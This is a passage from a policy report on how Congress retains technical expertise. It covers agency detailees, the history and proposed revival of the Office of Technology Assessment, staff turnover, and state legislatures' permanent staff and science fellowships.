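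Individual offices have little reason to hire permanent technologists on their own. A member on a flat budget who can get a fellow for free would have to give up another aide to hire a technologist, who might leave within two years anyway. A few may still do it. Irwin (2026) reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that Representative Nathaniel Moran is recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff, and that she could find no other House member who had hired someone to work only on AI.

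## What do specialists lent by agencies contribute?

Congressional committees can also borrow experts from federal agencies. These detailees, often mid-career civil servants, work for a committee for about a year and then return to an agency. They usually cost the committee nothing and, unlike most fellows, know how an agency works from the inside. But the committee may oversee the agency they return to.

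### From request to return

*Don't Sweat the Details!* (Mills and Selin 2017), the first systematic study of the practice, draws on interviews with 12 committee staff directors and three detailees. Most often, a committee asks for a particular official whom its staff have come to trust over years of phone calls. It can also ask an agency for a list of candidates, which one House staff director called the "crapshoot" method. Occasionally an agency offers someone, to improve its relations with Congress or to broaden a promising employee's experience.

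Agencies don't like giving up their best people. One Senate staff director said that every agency refused at first but agreed after a talk with the department's secretary. The committee already had four detailees on its investigations unit, and the director would tell the secretary that they could be "doing other things or investigating your agency".

Once the agency agrees in writing, the committee's chair asks another committee for permission. The chair signs the request even when the detailee will work for the minority, and chairs rarely refuse to sign, since they may be in the minority themselves one day. Permission is mostly a formality, and several staff directors, including the one at the Senate committee that grants it, could not remember a request being denied.

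The terms below come from the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023, updated June 2026) and the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Expenditure Authorizations and Requirements for Senate Committees* (2025). Mills and Selin report that the Senate has no cap.

| | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | Committee on House Administration | Committee on Rules and Administration |
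| Longest term | 12 months, or the end of the two-year Congress if sooner | The end of the following February |
| Who pays the salary | The agency, unless the committee agrees to repay it | The agency, unless the committee agrees to repay it |
| Most detailees allowed | 10 percent of the committee's staff ceiling, rounded down | No limit |

A House committee with a ceiling of 59 staff can therefore have five detailees. They don't count towards the 59.

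The 1946 law behind these loans forbids committees to take on agency staff without written permission. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, reasoned in *Detail of Law Enforcement Agents to Congressional Committees* (1988) that Congress would not have restricted such loans, known as details, unless they were already lawful.

Agencies can spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, which limits when they may lend staff for free. Under a GAO decision, an agency can go unpaid if the work helps it carry out one of its own purposes, or if the loans are brief, involve very few people, cost little, and are the only way to get the help. The Office of Legal Counsel doubted that working for a committee was part of a law enforcement agency's mission, and advised the Justice Department to insist on repayment. The National Institutes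 of Health, the main federal biomedical research agency, says it has a separate policy chapter for loans to Congress because it handles them very differently from loans between executive agencies.

The time limits make continuity harder. Every current House detail must end by early January 2027, just as a new House takes office, and Senate details can run until the end of February. But committees can apparently renew details. The Congressional Directory (2018) lists an official from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, on the Senate Agriculture Committee's minority staff in October 2018. The Congressional Directory (2020) lists the same person there 21 months later.

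When the detail ends, the agency gets back someone who has seen how a bill moves and knows the committee's staff. The committee keeps only the detailee's memos and phone number, as it does when a fellow leaves, but detailees are easier to find later because they usually return to a known post.

### Auditors and laboratory scientists

The Government Accountability Office also lends staff to committees for up to a year. GAO works for Congress, so its detailees don't have loyalties divided between two branches of government. They are more likely to have experience auditing programmes than running them. GAO also has a permanent technology team that committees can consult without borrowing staff.

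Most scientists at the Department of Energy's national laboratories are not federal employees, because universities and companies run nearly all of the laboratories under contract. The rules on details cover staff of government departments and agencies, so a laboratory scientist better fits the House's definition of a fellow as someone on a mid-career education programme whose usual employer keeps paying their salary. The House cap on detailees would not apply to that person. There seems to be no published count of laboratory scientists working in Congress.

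### How many there are

There is no complete count of detailees. Mills and Selin produced the best partial one by searching every edition of a commercial staff directory, the *Congressional Yellow Book*, from 1997 to 2015. They found that each committee had, on average, between one and two detailees a year. With about 40 committees, that would be between 40 and 80 people across Congress, roughly as many as the 53 fellows AAAS and TechCongress placed there in their latest classes.

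Detailees were distributed very unevenly. In three-quarters of cases, a committee had none in a given year, so given the overall average, the committees that did use them must have averaged between four and eight. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had 25 in 2014, the highest number in the study.

Mills and Selin report that the number of detailees more than quadrupled over 20 years. Some of that rise could reflect better record-keeping, since the directory did not list detailees consistently until 1997. The count also includes people who are not policy experts, such as a detailee to the Senate Agriculture Committee in 2020 from the Government Publishing Office, which prints Congress's documents.

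No published figures break down the total number of detailees by agency or subject, so nobody can say how many have worked on technology. House committees must now list their detailees in monthly public reports, with start and end dates. Someone could compile a current House count from these reports, but the rules don't require them to name each detailee's agency or describe the work.

### What a detailee knows

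A committee that wants to know how an agency would apply a draft clause can send it a formal question. The agency then coordinates its answer with the rest of the administration, and the committee may vote before the answer arrives. A detailee can answer the same afternoon. One staff director called this "triage technical assistance", quicker but less polished than the agency's official reply.

Detailees also know who inside the agency is writing a rule and when it is likely to come out. One told Mills and Selin about passing on the name of the official in charge, the number of public comments and the likely points of dispute. A fellow with a doctorate in the same subject would have to phone the agency to find this out. Detailees from defence or intelligence agencies often have a security clearance, which is rare among scientists straight from a university.

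The study's technology example is a NASA employee on detail to a committee, who met regularly with space companies to hear their concerns. Before the chair met with a company, the detailee wrote a memo explaining what it did and wanted. When the committee worked on legislation, the detailee checked the text with the companies and collected their suggestions. An aerospace engineer on a fellowship could have judged whether a company's technical claims were plausible, while the NASA employee was more likely to know how the agency had dealt with the company before. However, NASA buys rockets and spacecraft from such companies, so the chair was getting advice about NASA's suppliers from a NASA employee.

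Mills and Selin also compared each committee's use of detailees with its workload. In both chambers, committees had more detailees when their members received more campaign contributions, which the researchers used to gauge interest group activity. This fits the NASA example, although contributions are an indirect measure. Senate committees also had more detailees when the agencies they oversaw issued more major regulations. House committees had fewer when they handled more bills, and committees in both chambers had fewer when they held more hearings. These are all correlations. The result on hearings surprised the researchers, because detailees often prepare hearings. Perhaps a committee with an insider on its staff has less need to question agency officials in public.

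### Can an agency's employee help to oversee the agency?

The R Street Institute's *The downsides of using executive agency detailees* lists divided loyalty first among the drawbacks of using detailees. Detailees soon return to their agencies, where managers decide on their promotions, so they have good reason not to embarrass those managers. In 1977, the Justice Department's own lawyers thought it natural for a department lawyer on detail to favour the department's positions.

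Four requests behind the 1988 opinion made the problem plain. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) proposed sending an agent to a House committee that wanted help in evaluating the DEA, then withdrew the request. A House subcommittee sent a second DEA agent back within days, and the FBI withdrew one of its two proposals. Of the four agents, only an FBI organised crime specialist, assigned to a Senate subcommittee, completed the detail.

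The Office of Legal Counsel worried mainly that agents lent to Congress might tell it about open investigations and internal deliberations. Some committees have the opposite worry, that detailees will leak information to the executive branch, and one staff director was reluctant to let them work on pending bills for that reason. Mills and Selin suggest this may help explain why busy House committees use fewer detailees.

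The formal safeguards do little to address detailees' loyalty to their home agencies. Senate detailees must sign the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct* (2025), which binds them to the same rules as Senate employees, including those on gifts and outside income. These rules would cover a detailee who took money from a contractor, but not one who went easy on a former boss. The Office of Legal Counsel recommended getting a specific description of the work in advance and looking for conflicts, but its advice was meant to protect the executive branch and covered only the Justice Department. Neither chamber's published rules on details forbid a committee to assign detailees to work involving their home agency.

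In practice, many staff directors keep detailees away from matters involving their home agency. Some told Mills and Selin that they would not let a detailee work on a hearing about that agency. This is sensible, but the next staff director can drop the practice. It also wastes some of what makes a detailee useful, because a CFTC official who can't work on the CFTC can offer expertise in derivatives but not knowledge of the agency.

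The objection that detailees may favor their home agencies is strongest when a committee is judging an agency's performance, and a detailee from that agency should not help with that work. The objection is much weaker for drafting legislation. If a detailee says a deadline is unworkable because the agency's computer systems can't produce the data, the committee can check the claim with GAO or a former official. No study seems to have tested whether committees with detailees are gentler on the agencies that lent them.

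### Lending after the workforce cuts

The Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in 2025, sometimes so fast that it had to reverse some of the cuts. The Food and Drug Administration fired nearly 50 people from its Office of Regulatory Policy, then ordered them back with a day's notice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump races to fix a big mistake* (2025). Committees ask to borrow regulatory specialists like these. PBS's *These federal employees were purged by DOGE* describes a similar recall of hundreds of workers at the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings.

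The cuts have probably reduced the supply of detailees, although no published figures confirm this. An agency that has lost a third of a team has little reason to pay one of the remaining members to work for Congress. Loans are also easy to cancel when an office shrinks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, reported that staff on loan to that office were believed to have returned to their home agencies. The office is part of the executive branch, but a committee's detailees could leave just as quickly.

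Politics may further reduce the number of specialists agencies lend. An agency must agree to each detail, and from January 2027 House Democrats will be asking for help from an administration they intend to investigate. Heckman (2026) reports in *Here’s how the Trump administration may face pushback from a Democrat-controlled Congress* that the senior Democrat on one House committee has already told agency heads to preserve their records.

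Mills and Selin found no clear link between the number of detailees and how far a committee's politics were from the president's, and concluded that both branches value the loans enough to ignore politics. However, their Senate estimate points to fewer detailees when the committee and the president are further apart, though it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07).

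An administration has tried to restrict details before. In 2003 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, proposed limiting them to six months and requiring its director to approve each one. Members of Congress were furious, including Republicans such as Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, and the Bush administration never put the rule into effect. Congress might find it harder to object if agencies said they had no staff to spare.

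### Hiring the people who left

In October 2026, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit* that some of the officials pushed out by the cuts in 2025 still couldn't find jobs that matched their skills. On 30 November, Newhouse reported that lawmakers and experts were urging former officials to take congressional jobs, and expected them to improve Congress's oversight and the way federal programmes work.

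House Judiciary Committee Democrats invite applications from lawyers and policy specialists for the new Congress on *Job Opportunities* (2025), a web page last updated on the morning after the election. The U.S. House of Representatives' *New Member Resume Bank* collects applications for newly elected members' offices, with separate banks for each party. Some offices were already looking for agency experience. A job notice circulated by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in February of that year listed work at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, as a preferred qualification.

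It is uncertain how many will apply. In an exit survey that *Government Executive* covered in November, 87 percent of civil servants who had been laid off or removed answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked if they would consider returning to federal service. That figure includes people who were unsure, and many of them may want their old jobs back rather than a job with a committee.

A former official has the same inside knowledge as a detailee, can stay longer than a year and doesn't depend on the agency for the next promotion. But someone dismissed in early 2025 will have been away for nearly two years when the new Congress meets, and may not know how the agency works now if it has been through several reorganisations. A detailee has a reason to go easy on the agency, and a former official it fired may want to be harsh on it. A committee would be wise to have a colleague check either one's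 work on that agency.

Money is the bigger obstacle to hiring experts. A committee on a flat budget can borrow an expert for nothing, while hiring one at the median professional's salary costs about $130,000 a year and uses up one of its posts. Federal retirees cost House committees even more, because the House charges the committee for the pension as well as the salary. A retired engineer with a $60,000 pension and a $130,000 salary would take $190,000 from the committee's budget, compared with $130,000 for a younger engineer who lost a job before qualifying for a pension. The pension and salary together can't exceed the maximum House salary.

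## Can a permanent expert office hold the knowledge instead?

A committee that loses its technology specialist would lose less expertise if Congress employed permanent experts whom every committee could consult. Congress had such experts from 1974 until 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA was a support agency, created by law in 1972, with up to 143 permanent staff who studied new technologies under a board drawn equally from both parties. Members have tried several times to bring it back, most recently with a bill in October 2026.

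The Office of Technology Assessment grew out of a complaint about the witnesses who advised Congress. In 1963, during a decade when Congress was voting on large scientific programmes, Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees got their advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Representative Chuck Mosher said during the 1972 debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

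### How a request became a study

Any committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Ordinary members could not, so with about 40 committees in Congress, fewer than one member in ten could formally make a request.

The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber. It approved the studies and appointed the director, a nonvoting member, for a term of up to six years. Because of the even split, neither party could choose the director alone.

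Staff then set up a panel for each study, made up of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. Contractors joined early to help define the question and supply knowledge the staff lacked. Outside reviewers checked the draft. The finished report set out several policy options without recommending one. According to Transformer, the committee that requested the study got the full report and all members got a summary. An in-depth study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take 18 months or more.

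The office produced about 750 publications, or roughly 35 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* lists subjects from defence and farming to health care, and the office also wrote about genetics.

Committees could use the knowledge of OTA's staff without waiting for a report. During the debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and also helped House and Senate committees model the effects of different provisions, according to a 2023 Brennan Center report. If aides changed jobs as often then as in later decades, few who worked on the first drafts would still have been in the same posts when the law passed. A permanent office could keep its data and models throughout.

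### Winning trust

The office had a bad start. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits the recovery to keeping politicians away from the daily work. The board stopped hiring staff and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, stayed out of partisan fights. The federation keeps the office's archive and supports its revival, so its account may favor the office.

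In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, and OTA refused the request. The Heritage Foundation thought the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, and accused at least one OTA division of putting politics before analysis. Yet it rated OTA's quality control as careful as GAO's and the Congressional Budget Office's. It had the most doubts about papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

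### Why Congress closed it

Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. A committee that requested an 18-month study more than six months into a two-year Congress would get it in the next one, possibly under a different chair. Defenders replied that the office also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice. This help would have been more useful to committees working on long-running subjects such as air pollution than to those facing a sudden vote.

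Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that it duplicated the work of GAO and CRS. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy with members' requests.

Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased. A balanced board could not fully solve this problem, because committee chairs requested the studies and every House chair had been a Democrat until 1995. The new Republican chairs had never been able to order a study. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives still have concerns about OTA's model and political baggage.

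In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Moran oversimplifies the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by describing it as a conservative blow for ignorance and deference to industry. Representative Henry Hyde, a conservative Republican, backed a plan to cut OTA from 190 jobs to 140, reduce its budget from $22 million to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm CRS, and the plan never became law. Republicans had promised to shrink Congress, and OTA was a whole agency they could close.

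The Federation of American Scientists thinks the underlying cause of OTA's closure was weak demand, because too few members had ever used the office. Later events give this some support. Committees at first asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for more studies, but requests then returned to their earlier level. GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and early 2020, and committee chairs could have pressed for more if they had badly missed OTA's reports.

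The office's closure may also have reduced demand. Ban and colleagues found fewer expert witnesses after the closure, which fits this explanation, since a committee without its own experts may not realise what it's missing.

### What Congress uses now

GAO began assessing technology as a trial in 2001, when Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on one assessment and report by June 2002. GAO chose biometric checks at the border and published its report in November 2002. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The Brennan Center counted 157 staff by August 2023, with plans for 165 the following year.

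| | OTA, early 1990s | GAO's technology team | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 143 permanent posts | 157 in 2023 | 609 in 2015, for all subjects |
| Main products | Long assessments with policy options, plus background papers | Technology assessments, short explainers, audits of science programmes | Overviews and personal advice |
| Speed | 18 months or more for a full report | About a year for the 2002 trial | Fastest of the three |
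| Who runs it | Director, under a board of 12 members of Congress | Comptroller General, who heads GAO | Director, within the Library of Congress |

Between 2019 and 2022, the GAO team produced 46 assessments and short explainers, about a third of OTA's yearly rate. The comparison is a little unfair to GAO, since OTA's total includes workshop proceedings and the GAO figure leaves out audits. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

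All three arrangements keep experts independent of the agencies and companies they write about. They differ more in how Congress can end them. GAO's technology assessments had no specific legal authority as of 2020, only instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. OTA had its own law, but Congress ended it by cutting off its funding. Being part of a large agency may protect an office better than a law does, because the office has no separate budget line for Congress to cut. A large agency can still shrink gradually, though. GAO lost nearly 35 percent of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and CRS lost more than 27 percent.

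There seem to be no published turnover rates for OTA, the GAO team or CRS's science analysts. The GAO team's growth implies that at least 108 of its 157 people in 2023 had joined within the previous five years, though some may have come from other parts of GAO. CRS has long-serving analysts, but it no longer details them to committees, a practice that once let a committee borrow someone who already knew Congress.

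In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress had asked to study its science advice, found demand for more of the personal advice that CRS gives. It also found a "modest gap" in help with finding outside experts, according to the American Institute of Physics. Staff wanted a standing list of experts instead of relying on each office's own contacts. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small science adviser's office. That office would help committees hire their own specialists, which matters because a committee can make little use of a report that nobody on its staff understands.

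The academy did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told Congress that reviving it wouldn't be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to for 25 years and might not sustain a revived office.

AI could make up for some of CRS's lost staff. The Committee on House Administration called a hearing on the subject, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), for 25 June. An aide can get a competent overview from an AI system in minutes without asking CRS. The trust that congressional staff place in CRS is harder to replace. The Brennan Center cites a study in which even the most ideological staff trusted support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views. CRS could work faster and keep that trust if its analysts checked what the AI wrote and took responsibility for it. Its reports on AI regulation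 would need particular care, because the company that supplied the model would have a stake in the subject.

### The 2026 bill

On 29 October 2026 Representative Mark Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946, which would revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors argue that Congress lost its unbiased technical advice just as the digital age began (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

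Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to one year. It would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. The bill specifies no funding.

Members introduced similar bills in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none advanced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) was plainly meant to fix the old office's weaknesses. It would have let any member request a study. The office would have tried to do equal numbers of studies for each party, and the leaders of both parties would have chosen the board jointly. Staff could have briefed members and helped with bills without asking the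 board first.

The two-week rule addresses the complaint about speed, but it could overwhelm a small office. If all 535 members asked one question a month, the office would get 6,420 a year, or about two a week for each person on a staff of 60, on top of its long studies. Under the 2023 bill, quick help was to draw on existing research and staff expertise, so the staff would also need time to build up both. Critics of the original OTA complained first that it wrote too many short analyses, and later that it neglected committees in favor of long-range ones.

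Quick answers would also get less scrutiny. A board of 12 busy politicians could hardly review each one within two weeks, and in 1984 Heritage was most suspicious of the work that had bypassed the board. The office could publish its quick answers so that each party could see what it was telling the other.

### Would one-year staff recreate the turnover problem?

They could, if there were too many of them. Suppose a share *s* of the staff serve for one year, and a fraction *p* of the permanent staff leave each year. The office's turnover rate is then

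s + (1 − s) × p.

If 10 percent of permanent staff leave each year, an office with one-fifth of its staff on one-year terms would lose 28 percent of its staff a year. With half on one-year terms, it would lose 55 percent. Its turnover would exceed the 18.5 percent average for House members' offices once about one in ten staff were temporary.

One-year staff would also be poorly suited to long studies. Someone who arrived at the start of an 18-month study would leave six months before it ended, and would probably spend the first few months learning how Congress works, as fellows do.

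However, the turnover rate overstates the damage if permanent staff run the studies and keep the records. The old OTA seems to have worked this way. Its reported workforce was between 193 and 210 in 1992 and 1993, well above its limit of 143 employees, probably because the count had started to include contractors. If so, between a quarter and a third of its workforce was temporary. The contractors supplied knowledge of new fields, where permanent staff fall behind fastest. An AI researcher who left a laboratory five years ago would know little about how today's systems are trained.

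The bill allows one-year appointments but does not require them, so the mix of temporary and permanent staff would depend on the director and the budget. A director unsure of next year's funding would find it easier to offer one-year appointments than permanent jobs. The office could then end up staffed by visitors who take most of what they have learned with them.

People on leave from companies also bring a conflict of interest. An engineer on leave from an AI company would return to it, as a detailee returns to an agency, so should not assess that company's products or rules that would affect it. The 1972 law bars the director and deputy director from other employment. Limits on other staff would have to come from the board's policies or a new law.

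### What it would cost

OTA received about $22 million in its last full year, or $21.3 million after a late cut. In today's money, that is between $45 million and $48 million. Proposed funding for a new office varies widely, partly because some proposals would pay only for starting it. The last column of the table shows how many permanent posts each amount would support at OTA's cost per post, about $336,000 in today's money, including contractors and other expenses.

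| Proposal | Yearly cost | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|
| House-passed budget for 2020, and the sponsors' most recent request | $6 million | 18 |
| Coalition letter, November 2026 | $20 million | 60 |
| OTA's last full year, in today's money | $48 million | 143 |
| Zach Graves's estimate for a full equivalent | About $100 million | 300 |

House Democrats proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment in 2019 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House approved $6 million for it that year, but the final spending law left the money out. A staff of eighteen could answer questions and commission work from others, but could not do many long studies of its own.

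The $20 million comes from the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), in which think tanks and researchers asked congressional leaders to restart OTA, perhaps as early as December's spending bill. Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation, signed it. The figure is consistent with his $100 million estimate because it would cover only setting up an office and hiring its first staff. The signatories say that OTA saved several times its cost through work on subjects such as government computer systems and spectrum auctions. OTA probably did save money, but it is hard to separate the effect of its reports from that of the officials who acted on them.

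The signatories also argue that the culture and mission of GAO and CRS will prevent them from filling the gap. One signatory heads the Federation of American Scientists, which had earlier published an alternative that looks cheaper. *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposed a group of about 100 people inside GAO's technology team to connect members with experts and maintain a collection of research. This would avoid arguments over OTA's reputation and use staff GAO has already hired, but it would leave the work under an agency whose main job is auditing.

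For $20 million, committees could instead hire about 150 professionals at the 2025 median salary, not counting benefits. These staff would know their committees' bills better than anyone in a central office. But many would lose their jobs whenever the House changed hands, unlike the staff of a nonpartisan office.

H.R. 10946 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could restart OTA under the old rules by funding it and appointing a new board. In 1995, the office's last year, the House never formally appointed its six board members.

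## Do state and foreign legislatures keep technical knowledge better?

Some state legislatures give most of their expert work to permanent nonpartisan staff, who keep their jobs when the majority changes. This ought to preserve knowledge better than Congress's system does. But there seem to be no published staff turnover rates for the states, so the comparison rests mainly on how they organise the work. Britain and Germany have both kept small parliamentary technology offices of the kind that Congress closed in 1995.

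### Large staffs and small ones

State legislatures range from full-time bodies with thousands of employees to part-time ones whose members have other jobs. The table gives averages from State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*, which predates the 2022 midterm elections.

| Type of legislature | Staff | Staff per legislator | Legislator's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 1,198 | 7.9 | $76,253 |
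| Hybrid | 622 | 4.6 | $29,978 |
| Part-time | 230 | 1.7 | $11,553 |

Congress has 36.7 staff per member, according to the same source. The state figures include clerks and people who work only during the session, so a part-time legislator may share one policy analyst with many colleagues.

The share of state legislative staff who work only during the session fell from 37 percent in 1979 to 15 percent in 2021, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Many legislatures turned session jobs into year-round ones, which should help them keep knowledge. Some also hired fewer session staff during the pandemic, which would lower the percentage without helping them keep knowledge.

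Legislatures with the smallest staffs have little room for specialists. In 2009, North Dakota had 32 permanent staff for 141 legislators and Wyoming had 39 permanent staff, compared with 2,090 in Texas. Wyoming's staff had grown from 18 in 1979, and NCSL's *The State of Staff* (2009) attributes most of the recent growth to a new research office and a public relations function.

### Colorado's permanent offices

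Colorado shows how a legislature can protect its expertise from election results. Each of its 100 members may pay aides for up to 1,800 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. The parties' staffs add about 44 posts. The four nonpartisan offices have about 274, according to Castle (2025), in *Organizational Structure of Colorado's Legislative Staff, FY 2025-26*.

These offices do much of what partisan committee staff do in Congress. Legislative Council Staff provides committee analysts, researchers and economists. The legal office drafts nearly all bills, and its lawyers check whether agencies had the power to make each new or amended rule. Each budget analyst covers particular departments year after year, and the State Auditor's office examines agencies' computer systems. Leaders of both chambers appoint the directors of the research, budget and legal offices without regard to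 party.

Many committee staff in Congress lose their jobs when the majority changes, but in Colorado a change would mostly affect party staff and aides. A Colorado analyst who had followed the same department for ten years could brief the new committee chair the next day.

The arrangement should preserve knowledge of the law and the agencies, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone understands machine learning. The 274 posts also include accountants, tour guides and technical support staff. Nonpartisan analysts can't easily advise a member on which rival to win over, and a member with less than one full-time aide has few other people to ask.

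A permanent post also doesn't ensure that someone stays in it. For *An Institution That Works* (Wood 2023), NCSL surveyed state legislative staff and, separately, their directors and personnel managers. Both groups named pay first among the causes of turnover, as House staff did. Respondents also wanted NCSL to provide turnover rates, which suggests that legislatures have trouble comparing themselves with one another. *Determinants of legislative staff turnover*, a doctoral dissertation, describes research on state staff as more limited than research on congressional staff.

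### When members leave on a schedule

Sixteen states limit how long people can serve in the legislature, most often to eight years in each chamber. This reverses the usual situation in Congress, where many members stay for decades while their aides come and go. If staff can preserve a legislature's knowledge, they should matter most in states with term limits.

Term limits can remove many members at once. After the 1998 election, 60 percent of the members of Michigan's lower house were new, and the share in the state's Senate reached 84 percent a few years later, according to Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*. Some experience stays in the legislature because members move to the other chamber. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the House to the Senate rose by 150 percent between 1994 and 2002.

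NCSL, two other legislative organisations and a group of political scientists spent three years studying the effects of term limits, using two large surveys and hundreds of interviews. They concluded that less experienced legislators lost influence to governors and lobbyists. Committee chairs had less time to learn, and relied on lobbyists for policy expertise and on staff for knowledge of the institution. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006) reports that in four detailed case studies, legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets after the limits took effect.

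The budget finding is the most useful, because it measures what legislators did. Much of the other evidence comes from asking people who had gained or lost influence. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) drew on a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states and also found that term limits strengthened governors and agencies and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. Comparing states with and without limits is a natural experiment of sorts, but voters chose most of the limits by ballot initiative, so the states that adopted them may already have differed from the others.

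The evidence that staff gained influence is weaker. In an earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell say only that power "possibly" moved towards staff. A new chair may depend on staff to explain what the last chair tried, yet still accept the governor's budget because the governor's agencies have far more people who know the programmes.

After 25 years, term limits in Michigan had not broken legislators' close ties to lobbyists, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Twenty-five years later, term limits have failed to deliver on their promise*. Supporters had expected term limits to weaken lobbyists. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that lobbyists could no longer rely on old friendships with senior members, and that new legislators asked agencies tougher questions.

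Both sides may be partly right. Lobbyists in Washington earn less once the senator they used to work for has left, so term limits probably destroy the value of some contacts. But term limits also make information scarcer inside the legislature, which helps a lobbyist who has followed an industry for 20 years. On technical subjects, that advantage could easily outweigh the loss of contacts.

North Dakota is trying to prepare for term limits by hiring staff. In 2022 its voters adopted an eight-year limit for each chamber, which should affect about a third of current legislators in 2028 and half in 2030. In 2025 the legislature approved 25 more staff for each of its next two two-year budgets, according to *Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026). That is a big increase for one of the smallest legislative staffs in the country, but it comes late. Even staff hired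 in mid-2025 will have only about three and a half years' experience when the first members leave.

The same report warns that under term limits, institutional knowledge often moves to executive agencies and legislators find it harder to track whether their laws are working. The second problem matters for AI laws because a bill's author may be out of office before the first enforcement case. Someone on the permanent staff would then have to know what the author intended.

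### California's science fellows

States have also copied the federal science fellowships. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit the legislature requested in 1988, began placing scientists with doctorates in legislative offices in 2009. Some legislators didn't want them. The programme's founders and managers, Alberts et al. (2025), recall being told, in effect, that scientists would only tell lawmakers what to do.

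CCST found that its early interviews, which resembled oral exams, selected some excellent scientists who then struggled in offices where priorities changed daily. It now scores applicants on leadership first, then communication, commitment, ability to benefit from the fellowship, and finally scientific and technical skill. Fellows get a month of training, much of it from former fellows, and then work for a year.

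By 2025 the programme had trained 172 fellows. CCST (2017) reported that the legislature or state agencies had hired half of its fellows at the end of their year, and UCSB GradPost's *2024 CCST Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (2023) put the share at "more than 50 percent". Both shares are well above the 27 percent of TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff, but they include agency jobs, and there seems to be no figure for the legislature alone.

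Unlike the federal programmes, California has a rough measure of how many alumni stay. In 2024, 36 percent worked in state government. If half of the 172 alumni had taken state jobs, about 86 people, and about 62 were still in one, then roughly seven in ten had stayed. The real share could be higher or lower, since some people may have joined the state government later, and moving from a committee to an agency counts as staying.

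In a survey after the fellowship's first decade, 89 percent of 67 former fellows said their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misinterpretation. Fellows are likely to remember such moments, so the figure is probably too high. Better evidence comes from the career of Laura Shybut, a 2017 fellow who became chief consultant, or senior aide, to the Assembly's Utilities and Energy Committee. By 2025 she had hosted new fellows for five years, which gives the committee both an experienced former fellow and new fellows with more recent knowledge.

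The funding is also unusual. Foundations paid at first, but the state contributed $31.5 million between 2019 and 2023, which let CCST complete a $30 million endowment. The endowment should permanently pay for up to ten fellows a year. At a 4 percent annual return, it would yield $120,000 for each of the ten. California's legislature can't end these places by withholding a year's money, which is how Congress closed its technology office. Donors still pay for most of the remaining places.

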